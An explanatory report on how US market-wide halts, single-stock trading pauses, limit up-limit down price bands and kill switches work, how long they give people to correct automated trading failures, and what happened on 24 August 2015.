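# Circuit breakers, trading halts and kill switches: do they give people time to correct automated failures?

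## What do trading halts and kill switches do, and what is recovery time?

In a stock market, a circuit breaker is a rule that automatically stops or limits trading when prices move by a set amount. American markets use several. A market-wide halt stops trading in all US stocks and stock options after a steep fall in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. A trading pause stops trading in one stock for at least five minutes. A kill switch blocks one firm's new orders, and usually cancels the ones already waiting, while everyone else goes on trading. Exchanges and regulators have introduced these devices piecemeal since 1988, usually after something had gone badly wrong.

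### How a stock market sets a price

Most trading runs through an order book, an exchange's current list of offers to buy and sell a stock. Suppose the highest price anyone will pay for a share is $20.00 (the bid) and the lowest anyone will accept is $20.02 (the ask). If a buyer wants 2,000 shares immediately but sellers are offering only 500 at $20.02, the order takes those 500 and then the next-cheapest offers, at $20.03 and then perhaps $20.10, and the price rises. A large sale likewise uses up the highest bids first, and the price falls. Liquidity is the amount a trader can buy or sell at once without moving the price far.

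Many of the orders waiting in the order book come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell a stock at the same time and earn the gap between the two prices. When prices drop fast, a market maker that keeps buying ends up owning a falling stock, so many offer to trade fewer shares, widen the gap or withdraw. This leaves fewer buy orders while many people are trying to sell, and each further sale pushes the price down more than the last.

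In an auction, the exchange instead collects orders for a while and then matches them at the single price at which the most shares can change hands. A seller can therefore trade with buyers who arrive a few minutes later, as well as those already bidding. Exchanges open the trading day with an auction and use a reopening auction to restart trading after a halt or pause.

The same stock trades on many exchanges, so a halt has to reach all of them. The primary listing exchange, where the company lists its stock, runs the opening and reopening auctions. The securities information processor (SIP) is the shared system that collects quotes and trades from every exchange and distributes prices and halt messages. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from large trading firms, describes the sequence in a market-wide halt.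 The SIP receives a new S&P 500 value every second and compares it with the day's trigger levels. When the index crosses one, the SIP sends out a message, and the primary listing exchanges then send a halt order for each of their stocks, more than 9,000 in all. Fifteen minutes later they begin the reopening auctions. Other exchanges in effect wait for the primary exchange to reopen a stock before they trade it.

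### Recovery time

Recovery time is the time between the first detectable sign of a fault and the point after which nobody can prevent or undo its damage. Within it, people have to notice the fault, work out what it is, choose a response and carry the response out. They succeed only if

**recovery time ≥ time to detect + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act**

In a hypothetical example of this inequality, a trading firm can afford to lose $30 million, and a faulty program starts losing $50,000 a second. The money lasts 600 seconds, so the recovery time is 10 minutes. The staff need two minutes to notice the problem, eight to find the faulty program, three to agree to shut it down and one to do it. This takes 14 minutes in total, so the firm is ruined four minutes before the program is shut down.

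If the exchanges halt the affected stocks for 15 minutes, starting five minutes after the first sign of failure, the program cannot trade during the halt. The recovery time therefore grows from 10 minutes to 25. The staff finish at minute 14, while the stocks are still halted and half the money is left.

Automation can shorten both the time a firm has to respond and the time it takes. A faster program that loses $1 million a second would lose the same $30 million in 30 seconds, long before a halt that starts in the fifth minute. The firm can also speed up its response. If an alarm detects the fault in one second and an electronic switch acts in one more, the total falls from 14 minutes to just over 11, because people still take eight minutes to diagnose the fault and three to decide what to do. To meet a 30-second deadline, the firm has to automate those steps too, for instance with a rule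 that cuts off any program once it has lost $5 million. Such a rule would act within about six seconds, but it would sometimes cut off a program that was working properly and losing money because of market conditions that day.

The example makes a halt look more effective than it is in two ways. First, a halt stops trading but does not protect the firm from losses on what it already holds. Shares bought by mistake may be worth less when the market reopens, and completed trades stand unless an exchange cancels them. Second, a circuit breaker responds to prices, so it will not trigger if a fault causes heavy losses at one firm without moving any price very far.

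### What a stop can accomplish

Stopping trading can keep a faulty program from adding to the damage and give people time to think. It can also bring buyers and sellers together for an auction, which may produce a sensible price even if nobody has understood what went wrong. If only the faulty participant is stopped, the others can carry on trading.

No single device does all of this. A market-wide halt interrupts losses, gives people time to think and ends in auctions, but it stops trading in thousands of stocks instead of isolating a firm, even when the trouble began at just one. A kill switch isolates the firm and caps its losses, but involves no auction. The usual example of a firm that needed a kill switch is Knight Capital, a broker whose software sent out runaway orders in August 2012.

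The difference matters for judging results. If trading in a stock pauses for five minutes and reopens near the old price, the auction has worked. But the buyers in that auction may all have been computers that recalculated a price, and the original fault may still be uncorrected.

### The 1987 crash and the Brady report

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. The Brady report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) put much of the blame on a handful of institutions. Some of them used portfolio insurance, which limits a fund's losses by selling mechanically as prices fall. These funds sold both shares and stock-index futures, which are contracts whose value follows an index. Three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of stock that day. Other investors expected more of this selling and sold ahead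 of it.

By midday on 20 October, heavy selling had led to many unplanned halts in individual stocks, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), a committee of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two main market regulators. Options and futures exchanges suspended trading without coordinating with one another. Rumours spread that some clearinghouses, which settle and guarantee trades, were in financial difficulty.

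The Brady report drew its main argument for circuit breakers from this. A market can absorb only so much one-sided selling, and beyond that point trading will stop one way or another. The choice is between a halt that everyone knows about in advance and what the report called "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

It expected three benefits from planned halts. First, firms would have time to settle their accounts and check that everyone was solvent. Second, traders could pause and evaluate while exchanges published the imbalance between buyers and sellers to attract bargain hunters. Third, even without a halt, a standing rule that trading might stop would make it harder for portfolio insurers to believe that they could sell huge amounts in a short time. They had built their strategy on this "illusion of liquidity".

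The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms conceded that halts can disrupt hedging and trap investors in positions they want to leave, but argued that a violent market traps them anyway. It also insisted that stocks, options and futures stop trading together, because in 1987 a blockage in one market had damaged the others. When the New York Stock Exchange's automated order system became unusable, traders could no longer buy cheap futures and sell the matching shares. Without those buyers, futures sank below the value of the shares, and that discount pulled share prices down.

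This is a strong case for planned halts when a market is close to breaking down. It is less relevant to a market whose systems are coping, and irrelevant to repairing faulty software. Portfolio insurance was working as its designers intended, but too many funds were using it at once.

### How the market-wide rule changed, 1988 to 2012

The exchanges adopted the first market-wide circuit breaker rule in October 1988, with the approval of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market. The MWCB Working Group describes the later versions.

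| Date of approval or adoption | Fall that triggers a halt | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | Dow down 250 points (then 12%) | 1 hour |
| | Dow down 400 points (then 19%) | 2 hours |
| July 1996 | Same points (by then 4.5% and 7%) | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
| January 1997 | Dow down 350 or 550 points (about 5.4% and 8.5%) | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
| April 1998 | Dow down 10% | 1 hour before 2:00 p.m.; 30 minutes until 2:30 p.m.; no halt later |
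| | Dow down 20% | 2 hours before 1:00 p.m.; 1 hour until 2:00 p.m.; later, rest of the day |
| | Dow down 30% | Rest of the day |
| May 2012 | S&P 500 down 7% or 13% | 15 minutes before 3:25 p.m.; no halt later |
| | S&P 500 down 20% | Rest of the day |

The 1996 change bears most directly on recovery time. In *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange, Inc.; Order Granting Approval* (1996), the SEC agreed with the exchange that technology and operating capacity had improved so much that traders might no longer need an hour or two to notice and respond to a large price move. In its view, halts of thirty minutes and an hour should be enough and would constrain trading less.

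This is a claim that better systems reduce the time people need, which is the right-hand side of the inequality. It is plausible for detecting a price move and sending a trade order, but less obviously true of diagnosis. The commission's order cites no measurement of how long any of these steps took. It also doesn't address whether the same technology might speed up the damage, though the commission had sharp price moves in mind, not faulty programs.

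Another defect was that the rule's triggers were fixed numbers of points, and the Dow had risen so far that a 250-point fall was no longer extraordinary. The exchanges raised the triggers in January 1997, but not by enough. On 27 October 1997, amid worry about turmoil in Asian markets, the Dow had fallen 350 points by 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped for the first time under the rule. Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m., but by 3:30 p.m. the loss had reached 550 points. That triggered a one-hour halt with only half an hour of the day left, so the market closed early. The next day the Dow rose 4.7%.

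SEC staff interviewed the busiest firms about that first half-hour halt. According to the SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), a few used it to check their orders and systems, but the great majority had their traders wait. No firm had a cash problem, and the staff noted that a fall of 4.54% had occurred on 11 earlier days since 1945. Because the firms had nothing to repair, the episode is a poor test of whether they could have used the time in an emergency.

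The 1998 rule set the thresholds for halts in percentages instead of points and reserved halts for much larger falls. It also made halts longer again. For most of the trading day, a 10% fall now triggered a one-hour halt, less than two years after the regulator had accepted that half an hour was enough.

No market-wide halt interrupted the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow dropped about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. After a five-second pause in trading of the main S&P 500 futures contract, it recovered within minutes. Most stocks and funds fell less than 10% from their 2:40 p.m. prices, but about 14% fell further, and a few traded at one cent.

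The Dow never reached the 10% trigger. Even if it had, trading would have continued, because the 1998 rule did not allow a halt at that level after 2:30 p.m. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, prices swung sharply in many individual stocks and funds, but the market as a whole did not fall far enough for a halt. In June 2010 the SEC approved five-minute trading pauses for individual stocks.

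The market-wide circuit breaker rule changed in May 2012 to make halts more meaningful in high-speed electronic trading, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022). The S&P 500 replaced the Dow as the reference index because it covers more stocks and makes halts easier to coordinate with the futures market. The triggers fell to 7%, 13% and 20%, which the MWCB Working Group describes as a compromise between levels that had proved too low in 1997 and too high in 2010.

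Halts at the two lower levels now last 15 minutes, slightly longer than the 2010 plunge. Before 2:00 p.m., they used to last an hour, or as much as two hours at the middle level. The SEC describes the change as a cut from 30 minutes, but that was the length only for a 10% fall between 2:00 and 2:30 p.m. Each of the lower levels can stop the market only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards. After the early close of 1997, regulators had wanted the market to reach a normal close whenever it could.

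## How do the limit up-limit down rules work?

In May 2012, the SEC approved both the new thresholds for market-wide halts and limit up-limit down (LULD), a set of rules for individual stocks. LULD forbids trades in a stock outside a moving range of prices, called the price band. If the stock's best quote stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses.

LULD replaced the single-stock pauses introduced in June 2010. Those pauses began only after a stock's price had moved 10% within five minutes, so the bad trades had already happened. A single mistyped order could stop trading in a healthy company's stock. LULD's price bands should prevent the bad trades, and trading pauses only if the pressure on the price persists.

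The exchanges filed their plan in April 2011. They phased out the old pauses as they phased in the bands, according to the *Limit Up/Down FAQ* from Cboe, an exchange operator. The bands took effect on 8 April 2013 for larger, heavily traded stocks, and later for almost all others.

### How the band moves

The band is set around a reference price, which is the average price of a stock's trades over the previous five minutes. The average isn't weighted by trade size, so a trade of 100 shares counts as much as a trade of 10,000. The day's first reference price is normally the stock's opening price on its primary listing exchange.

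The SIP recalculates the average continuously, but it adopts a new reference price only if the average has moved at least 1% from the one in force. Each reference price also has to stay in force for at least 30 seconds, so the band shifts at most twice a minute. If nobody trades for five minutes, the old reference price remains. The formula is

**price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)**

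The percentage depends on the stock's closing price on the previous day and on its tier. Tier 1 contains the stocks in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, another index of large American companies. It also contains the more heavily traded exchange-traded products (ETPs), which are funds or notes that trade like a stock and track a basket of assets. Tier 2 contains nearly everything else. The plan text in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets these percentages:

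| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3.00 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3.00 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less |

Leveraged ETPs, which aim to multiply the gains and losses of what they track, belong to Tier 2 and have bands that widen in proportion to their leverage. A fund with threefold leverage and a price above $3 may move 30% either way. From 3:35 p.m. until the close at 4:00 p.m., the percentages double for all Tier 1 stocks and for Tier 2 stocks priced at $3 or less.

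LULD limits how fast a price can move but not how far, because the reference price follows the market. In a steady fall, the five-minute average is roughly the price two and a half minutes earlier. A Tier 1 stock therefore has to lose close to 2% a minute to get 5% below its average. A $25 stock that lost 20 cents a minute could reach $19 in half an hour without touching its band.

This suits a rule aimed at sudden gaps in the order book, but it means a program that does damage slowly will not trigger a pause. The band also depends on the SIP calculating it correctly, and in June 2024 faulty price bands disrupted trading.

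### From the edge of the band to the auction

Whether a stock pauses depends on its quotes. The SIP compares the band with the highest bid and the lowest ask across all exchanges. If the price is falling and the lowest ask reaches the lower edge of the band, sellers still have shares to sell at the lowest price the rules allow, and the stock enters a limit state. If the price is rising, the stock enters a limit state when the highest bid reaches the upper edge.

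The SIP marks the quote at the edge and freezes the band. Trading can continue at the edge or inside the band. Buyers may still bid below the band, but the SIP flags those bids as non-executable.

The limit state ends if buyers buy all the shares on offer at the edge of the band, or the sellers cancel their orders, within 15 seconds. The SIP immediately calculates a new band from the last five minutes of trades, including those made during the limit state. If any of the shares are still on offer after 15 seconds, the primary listing exchange declares a trading pause on every exchange.

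During the pause nobody can trade the stock, but traders can enter and withdraw orders. After five minutes the primary listing exchange tries to restart trading with a reopening auction. The stock can reopen at a price outside the old band, but the exchange applies a separate range, called an auction collar, and can extend the auction if the price would fall outside it. The exchanges reworked this procedure after a wave of pauses on 24 August 2015. The auction price becomes the new reference price.

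If a stock is still paused ten minutes before the close, the exchange skips the reopening and goes straight to the closing auction. If a technical fault prevents the primary listing exchange from reopening a stock, the other exchanges can resume trading it, but no sooner than ten minutes after the pause began. The price band is then three times its normal width for the first 30 seconds of trading.

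### A $25 stock, second by second

The LULD Plan Operating Committee consists of representatives of the exchanges and of the brokerage industry's self-regulator. Its *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a Tier 1 stock with a reference price of $25.00. Five percent of that is $1.25, so the stock's price band runs from $23.75 to $26.25.

Two hypothetical cases show what the band does. In the first, a trader who wants to sell 1,000 shares types 100,000 and accepts any price down to $20. In the second, the company announces that it has lost its largest customer, and investors now think a share is worth about $23.

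| Time | Mistyped order | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | The stock trades at about $25.00. | The stock trades at about $25.00. |
| 11:00:01 | The order uses up every bid down to $23.75. The exchange may not show the remaining shares at a lower price, so it offers them at $23.75. The next bid is $23.50. A limit state begins. | Many sellers use up every bid down to $23.75 and offer more shares there. The next bid is $23.00. A limit state begins. |
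| 11:00:07 | The firm's software finds that the order is too large and cancels the rest. The limit state ends, and the SIP publishes a new band of $23.71 to $26.20. | Buyers have taken some of the shares at $23.75, but thousands remain. |
| 11:00:16 | The stock trades near $25.00 again. | The 15 seconds are up. The primary listing exchange declares a pause. |
| 11:05:16 | | The auction matches buyers and sellers at $23.00. The new band runs from $21.85 to $24.15. |

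The band in the first case barely moves because a few bad trades have little weight in the average. If the previous five minutes contained 300 trades at $25.00 and the mistake added 20 at an average of $24.30, the new reference price is $24.96. The trader has still sold shares too cheaply, but none for less than $23.75. Without a band, the order could have kept selling at prices down towards $20.

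In the second case, the stock rightly ends up 8% lower, because the news was real and there was no fault to correct. The pause gave buyers five minutes to read the announcement and decide what they would pay.

The limit state can also end a third way, if trading programs buy everything offered at $23.75 within a second or two because the price looks low. If enough of the recent trades took place at low prices, the new band is then lower. A stock can fall in steps this way, through several limit states, without a pause.

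### Why a straddle state need not cause a pause

A stock is in a straddle state when one side of its best quote is outside the band and the other is inside. In the Operating Committee's example, the $25 stock has a highest bid of $23.50, below the band, and a lowest ask of $26.00, within it. The rules forbid selling at $23.50, but anyone can buy at $26.00.

In a limit state, traders are trying to buy at the top of the price band or sell at the bottom. In a straddle state, the best bid and offer are far apart, as they often are when few people are quoting a stock. The primary listing exchange may pause trading in a straddle state if trading looks abnormal, but it doesn't have to. Automatic pauses would be unworkable because there were 1,038,459 straddle states in 2025, or more than 4,000 on an average trading day.

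The Operating Committee attributes most straddle states to wide quotes at the start of the day, which narrow as trading gets going. Its counts only partly support this. About a third of the straddle states in 2025 came in the first 15 minutes, and 59% came between 9:45 a.m. and 3:35 p.m. But they were some 13 times as common per minute in the opening period as in the middle of the day.

### What happened in 2025

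| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit states | 75,217 | 97,195 |
| Trading pauses | 8,787 | 10,763 |
| Pauses as a share of limit states | 11.7% | 11.1% |

On an average trading day in 2025, the roughly 10,800 stocks and ETPs entered 389 limit states and 43 pauses. Most pauses were in the stocks of smaller companies. Tier 2 stocks priced at $3 or more, excluding ETPs, made up 41% of the securities and had about 65% of the pauses. The thousand or so large-company stocks in Tier 1 together had fewer than one pause every two days.

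Only 11.1% of limit states turned into pauses, so nearly nine in ten cleared within 15 seconds. An alert trader might cancel a mistyped order in that time, but nobody can work out why a program is misbehaving, let alone agree on what to do about it. Most limit states therefore probably ended because programs withdrew their orders or other programs bought at the edge of the band.

In the remaining cases, people have a little over five minutes. That is enough to read a news story or check a list of open orders, but well short of the 14 minutes the staff needed in the earlier example of a faulty trading program. The pause also covers only one stock. A program that trades hundreds of stocks can keep losing money in the others, and it can start trading the paused stock again as soon as the pause ends.

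The band may help such a firm more than the pause does. It rules out the worst prices, which limits how much the firm can lose on each share, so the firm's money lasts longer and it has more time to recover. The band limits these losses even before anyone notices the fault.

Limit states come in clusters, so the 11.1% probably understates how often an episode gives people a five-minute pause. The Operating Committee sorted each stock's trading days by how volatile its quotes were. In 2024, Tier 1 company stocks had 28 days in the most volatile group, counting each stock separately, and on those days a stock entered 135 limit states on average. If a stock enters ten limit states in a row and only the tenth leads to a pause, the conversion rate is 10%, even though the episode ended in a pause. The share of episodes that end in a pause cannot be calculated from the published counts.

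The counts also cannot show how many faults the bands prevented. They do not separate mistyped orders and runaway programs from bad news or a thin order book. If the bands stop an order from trading at $20, there is no record of the damage that trade would have done. Faults that never move a price are missing from the figures. The 29% rise in limit states could therefore mean that the bands stopped more errors in 2025, or only that small stocks had a more turbulent year.

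The Operating Committee concluded that the bands need no recalibration, mainly by comparing 2025 with 2024. That comparison would reveal a sudden change in how the rules work, but not a band that had been too wide or too narrow all along.

A comparison with the years before LULD is more informative. *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, a paper by SEC staff (Moise and Flaherty, 2017), compares pauses and "clearly erroneous" trades, which exchanges may cancel, before and after the rules took effect. A fall in erroneous trades would be closer to a measure of prevented harm, although trading changed in other ways over the same years.

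### The permanent plan of 2019

LULD ran as a pilot for six years. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), the pilot was meant to let the public, the exchanges and the commission see how LULD worked before deciding whether to keep it. The SEC made it permanent on 11 April 2019 and added regular reviews, which is why the annual counts exist.

The same amendment narrowed the bands near the open and close. Under the older text in NYSE's *Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility*, the percentages doubled for every stock from 9:30 to 9:45 a.m. and again from 3:35 p.m. The amendment ended the morning doubling for all stocks and the afternoon doubling for Tier 2 stocks above $3. For the $25 stock, the band in the first 15 minutes shrank from $22.50–$27.50 to $23.75–$26.25.

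Narrower bands catch errors sooner, but they also stop more genuine price moves. Many of those moves come just after the opening, when traders react to overnight news. In 2025, 17% of all pauses occurred in the first 15 minutes, which make up only 4% of the trading day.

### Overnight trading

Until December 2026, LULD applied only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m., and American exchanges were closed overnight. People traded at night on private venues, several of which had adopted their own limits, usually 20% above and below a fixed price. When the exchanges prepared to open at night, they proposed similar limits. The SEC received no comments on the proposal and approved it on 5 August 2026 in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026).

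The overnight bands apply from 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m. and stay fixed throughout. Each primary listing exchange sets them from two prices, the official close and the last regular-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m., so that they reflect news after the close. The lower edge is 20% below the lower of the two prices, and the upper edge is 20% above the higher. If the $25 stock closes at $25.00 and its last regular-sized trade by 7:45 p.m. is at $24.00, its overnight band runs from $19.20 to $30.00, more than four times as wide as its daytime band.

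The band is even wider for cheaper stocks. Each edge must be at least $3 from its reference price, or $1 if the stock closed below $1. A $10 stock can therefore move 30% either way, and a stock at $3 or less has no effective lower limit.

There are no automatic pauses at night, because the exchanges judged that too few people would be trading for a reopening auction to restart trading reliably. Instead, the primary listing exchange may halt a stock at its discretion, for example if traders keep sending orders at prices outside the band. Such a halt lasts until the night session ends at 4:00 a.m.

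A halt declared at 10:00 p.m. lasts six hours, which is ample time to find a faulty program. But exchange staff first have to notice the trouble and decide that it deserves a halt. Until they do, the program can keep selling at $19.20. In the daytime, trading would have stopped automatically after 15 seconds at the edge of the band, but the halt would have left little time to find the fault.

The exchanges expect prices to reach the bands only rarely. They examined trading on Blue Ocean, one of the private venues, and counted the securities whose prices moved at least 18%, as a stand-in for those that would reach a 20% limit. They found about one a night on average, and none were S&P 500 stocks. They acknowledged that this count misses orders that Blue Ocean had rejected for being too far from the reference price. The exchanges chose to end the bands at 4:00 a.m. so that prices could respond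 freely to the results many companies publish before the market opens. No price bands apply from 4:00 to 9:30 a.m. or in the evening session from 4:00 to 8:00 p.m.

Overnight trading began on the planned date. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Exchanges Launch 23-Hour Trading, Five Days a Week* (2026) lists Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, Cboe EDGX, MEMX and 24X as the participating exchanges and cites SEC chairman Paul Atkins for the first session's hours, 9:00 p.m. on Sunday 6 December to 4:00 a.m. on Monday. The market is still small. Overnight trades on the existing venues made up 0.8% of all trading volume between April and June, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US stock markets launch overnight trading* (2026).

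The exchanges call these rules a first phase. They plan to introduce bands in late 2027 that move during the night and may be narrower. They have promised data on how the current bands perform, starting with the first full quarter of overnight trading, which ends in March 2027.

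## What went wrong on 24 August 2015?

The price bands had been in force for just over two years when a sell-off first tested them across the whole market. On Monday 24 August 2015, after steep falls in Asia, American stocks opened sharply lower and many dropped much further within minutes. Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) counted 1,278 trading pauses that day, compared with 39 on a typical day, in their report for NYSE, *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*. The market-wide halt never triggered, even though the S&P 500, valued at live prices, had fallen past the 7% threshold.

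Investors were selling on bad news, and investigators did not trace any of this to a faulty program. Most of the safeguards worked as intended, but much of the trouble came from how the safeguards affected one another.

### The first fifteen minutes

SEC staff reconstructed the morning in a research note in December 2015, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints their summary. The summary follows SPY, the most heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500.

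| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 9:30 | SPY falls more than 5% below Friday's close. |
| 9:25 | The main S&P 500 futures contract, down 5%, reaches its own price limit and stops trading for five minutes. |
| 9:30 | Regular trading begins. SPY opens 5.2% down. |
| By 9:35 | SPY reaches its low for the day, 7.8% down. NYSE has opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it lists. |
| By 9:40 | SPY is back above its opening price. |
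| 9:45 | Price bands narrow to half their opening width, and 50 pauses begin. NYSE has opened 86% of its S&P 500 companies. |

Many sellers used market orders, which set no price limit. Between 9:30 and 10:00, NYSE executed 6.5 times as many shares as usual through market orders. Wilson and colleagues think many of these orders began as stop-loss orders, which instruct a broker to sell once a stock falls to a set level. Like portfolio insurance in 1987, stop-loss orders turn a fall into more selling. They also guarantee a sale but not a price. In InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016), the financial adviser Theodore Feight recalled that his clients lost $5.5 million within three minutes of the opening. He had placed orders to sell after a 15% fall, but they went through about 30% down.

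Meanwhile there were far fewer buyers. SEC staff measured quoted depth, the number of shares that traders were offering to buy or sell within 19 cents of the best price. For the largest companies, depth was more than 70% below its level in a normal opening, while trading volume was more than five times as high. Depth in ETPs was down more than 90%, and volume in most of them had also risen more than fivefold. For most ETPs, trading volume per quoted share was therefore roughly 50 times its usual level.

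Of the 41 largest companies, 21 (51%) fell by at least 10%, compared with 30% of the 4,000 or so others. Six of the 41 dropped more than 20% below Friday's close soon after opening, yet only one of the six had a trading pause. A stock could fall that far without a pause because the day's first price band is based on the opening price and, in 2015, was still twice the normal width. A large company's stock that closed at $100 on Friday and opened at $88 could fall to $79.20 without leaving its band.

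### Why market makers withdrew

NYSE had the consulting firm McKinsey interview market makers and others about that morning. Many market makers said they had wanted to buy more but could not, and several of the obstacles they named were safeguards. Because the futures had reached their limit, market makers found it harder to hedge (offset the risk of the shares they bought). Some feared that a market-wide halt would trap them in those shares. Short selling (selling borrowed shares) is another way to hedge, but more than 2,000 securities had fallen far enough to trigger restrictions on it.

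Market makers also worried that exchanges would cancel trades afterwards. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a firm that buys 100 shares of a fund at $96.00 and sells them at $96.10, for a profit of $10. If the exchange later cancels only the purchase, and the fund has recovered to $103, the firm has to buy replacement shares at that price and loses $690. The exchanges ended up cancelling very few trades, but market makers could not have known that at 9:35.

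The firms' own controls removed more buyers. SEC rules require brokers to cap the risk that a trading program can take on, and some programs reached the cap and could send no more orders until a person overrode it. Others probably shut themselves down. A program designed for gaps of a few hundredths of a percent between a fund's price and the value of its holdings may have a fail-safe that treats a gap ten times larger than any before as a data error.

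It is prudent for a single firm to stop trading when its data look wrong. A program that keeps trading on bad data can bankrupt its owner, and if one market maker drops out, the others normally fill the gap. On 24 August the prices were real, and many firms received the same signal at the same time. Market makers had an interest in blaming the rules, so their account of why they withdrew deserves some caution, but the fall in quoted depth confirms that they did withdraw.

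### Why funds paused again and again

Of the 1,278 pauses, 1,058 were in 327 ETPs and 220 were in other securities, according to SEC figures reported by InvestmentNews. Four-fifths of ETPs had no pauses, while the rest averaged more than three each. On NYSE Arca, the exchange that lists most ETPs, 79 securities had five or more pauses each, accounting for 552 of the exchange's 999 pauses.

An ETP normally trades close to the value of what it holds because market makers profit from any gap. If a fund that holds $50 of stocks per share sells for $48, a market maker can buy the fund, sell the stocks and keep about $2. To do this, it needs current prices for the stocks and a way to sell them. That morning many NYSE stocks had not opened and some others had paused, so buying an underpriced fund became riskier, and fund prices fell further. As funds paused too, market makers could no longer use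 them to hedge or to value related stocks and funds that were still trading.

Missing prices explain only part of the damage. QQQ, a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index, holds no NYSE stocks, and every stock it holds opened at 9:30. It still traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37. *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) reports that QQQ's discount was as large as that of IVV, an iShares S&P 500 fund.

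IVV is an even better comparison, because SPY and Vanguard's fund VOO hold the same stocks. Cornerstone Research, an economic consulting firm, compared the three for the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017). SPY and VOO stayed fairly close to the futures price, while IVV strayed far from it. The gaps between bid and ask in SPY and VOO were about six times their usual size. Trading in IVV paused twice, and between the pauses its bid-ask gap widened to more than 250 times the average. Anyone watching SPY could have seen roughly what IVV was worth, so the problem was a shortage of firms willing to trade IVV rather than a lack of information about the S&P 500.

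In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy found that pauses resulted from a surge in volume combined with a withdrawal of liquidity. Funds that usually moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause, while those that traded heavily relative to their number of shares were less likely to. Together, these factors distinguished well between otherwise similar funds that did and did not pause, but they do not explain why liquidity was withdrawn.

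Cornerstone also found that regular trading was important. It examined 462 exchange-traded funds on which investors could trade options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell at a set price.

| Average daily volume of the fund | Funds | Funds that paused |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 million shares (excluding SPY) | 47 | 1 (2%) |
| 500,000 to 5 million | 127 | 23 (18%) |
| Less than 500,000 | 287 | 66 (23%) |

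Trading paused in 90 of the 462 funds, but not in SPY. The SEC's covering memo gives 90 as the number of funds without a pause, which contradicts Cornerstone's own counts. One fund paused 11 times, so trading in it was halted for at least 55 minutes.

The disturbance also spread to options. When a fund paused, its options stopped trading too, and even between pauses they went longer without firm bids and offers than options on other funds. But SPY never paused, and the average gap between bid and ask on its options still rose from 33 cents to $4.22 in the first half hour. Futures were much less affected. The gap in the main S&P 500 contract was only about 50% wider than usual while trading in IVV was disrupted. Cornerstone called its work exploratory and did not try to separate the effect of the pauses from that of the sell-off.

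Four flaws in the rules made repeated pauses more likely.

Some securities started the day with bad reference prices. If a security had no opening trade, its first reference price was the midpoint between the bid and the ask. Suppose a thinly traded fund closed on Friday at $48, and on Monday the highest bid is $20 and the lowest ask is $50. The midpoint is $35, which gives an opening price band of $28 to $42. A buyer willing to pay $44 can bid no more than $42. Because that bid is at the edge of the band, the fund pauses after 15 seconds, even though nobody has traded a share.

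NYSE Arca's auctions could reopen a fund only at a price within a set range of its last price. If there were too many sell orders to match within that range, some stayed unfilled. Other exchanges could resume trading after ten minutes even if the primary listing exchange had not reopened the fund. The unfilled orders then pushed the price to the edge of its band again.

Exchanges could start or resume trading before the SIP sent a new price band, so for a few milliseconds after an opening or reopening, trades could take place at any price. Wilson and colleagues found 4,059 trades outside the bands that day, in 453 securities.

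Prices could fall quickly while the bands were wide, but after 9:45 they had to recover within bands half as wide. One market maker called this "‘elevator down’ at the open and ‘stairs up’ at 9:45". Suppose a heavily traded fund worth $50 has dropped to $40. After 9:45 it can rise only 5%, to $42, before trading pauses. If each auction also raises the price by no more than 5%, the fund pauses four times, at $42.00, $44.10, $46.31 and $48.62, before it can trade at $50 again. That takes more than 20 minutes, even if every buyer knows from the start what the fund is worth.

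This last flaw affected a large share of the day's pauses. More than 60% came when prices were rising, and 88% of those began after the bands narrowed.

### Why the market-wide halt did not trigger

The market-wide rule depends on the official S&P 500 index, which S&P Dow Jones Indices calculates. On 24 August, the index fell much less than anything else that tracked the same 500 companies, according to the SEC staff's summary in Hedge Fund Alpha.

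| Measure | Largest fall from Friday's close |
|---|---|
| Official S&P 500 index | 5.2% |
| Main S&P 500 futures contract | 7% |
| Price of SPY | 7.8% |
| Value of SPY's holdings at live prices | 8% |

S&P Dow Jones took each stock's price only from its primary listing exchange. Until NYSE opened a stock, the index used Friday's closing price, as if the stock had not moved. In simplified form,

**fall in the official index = share of the index that has opened × average fall in the opened stocks**

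If every stock had fallen 8% but only 65% of the index by weight had opened, the index would have fallen 0.65 × 8% = 5.2%. The real falls were uneven, but at 9:35, around SPY's low, NYSE had opened only 53% of its S&P 500 listings by value. The official index stayed well above live prices until about 9:42, by which time the market had largely bounced back.

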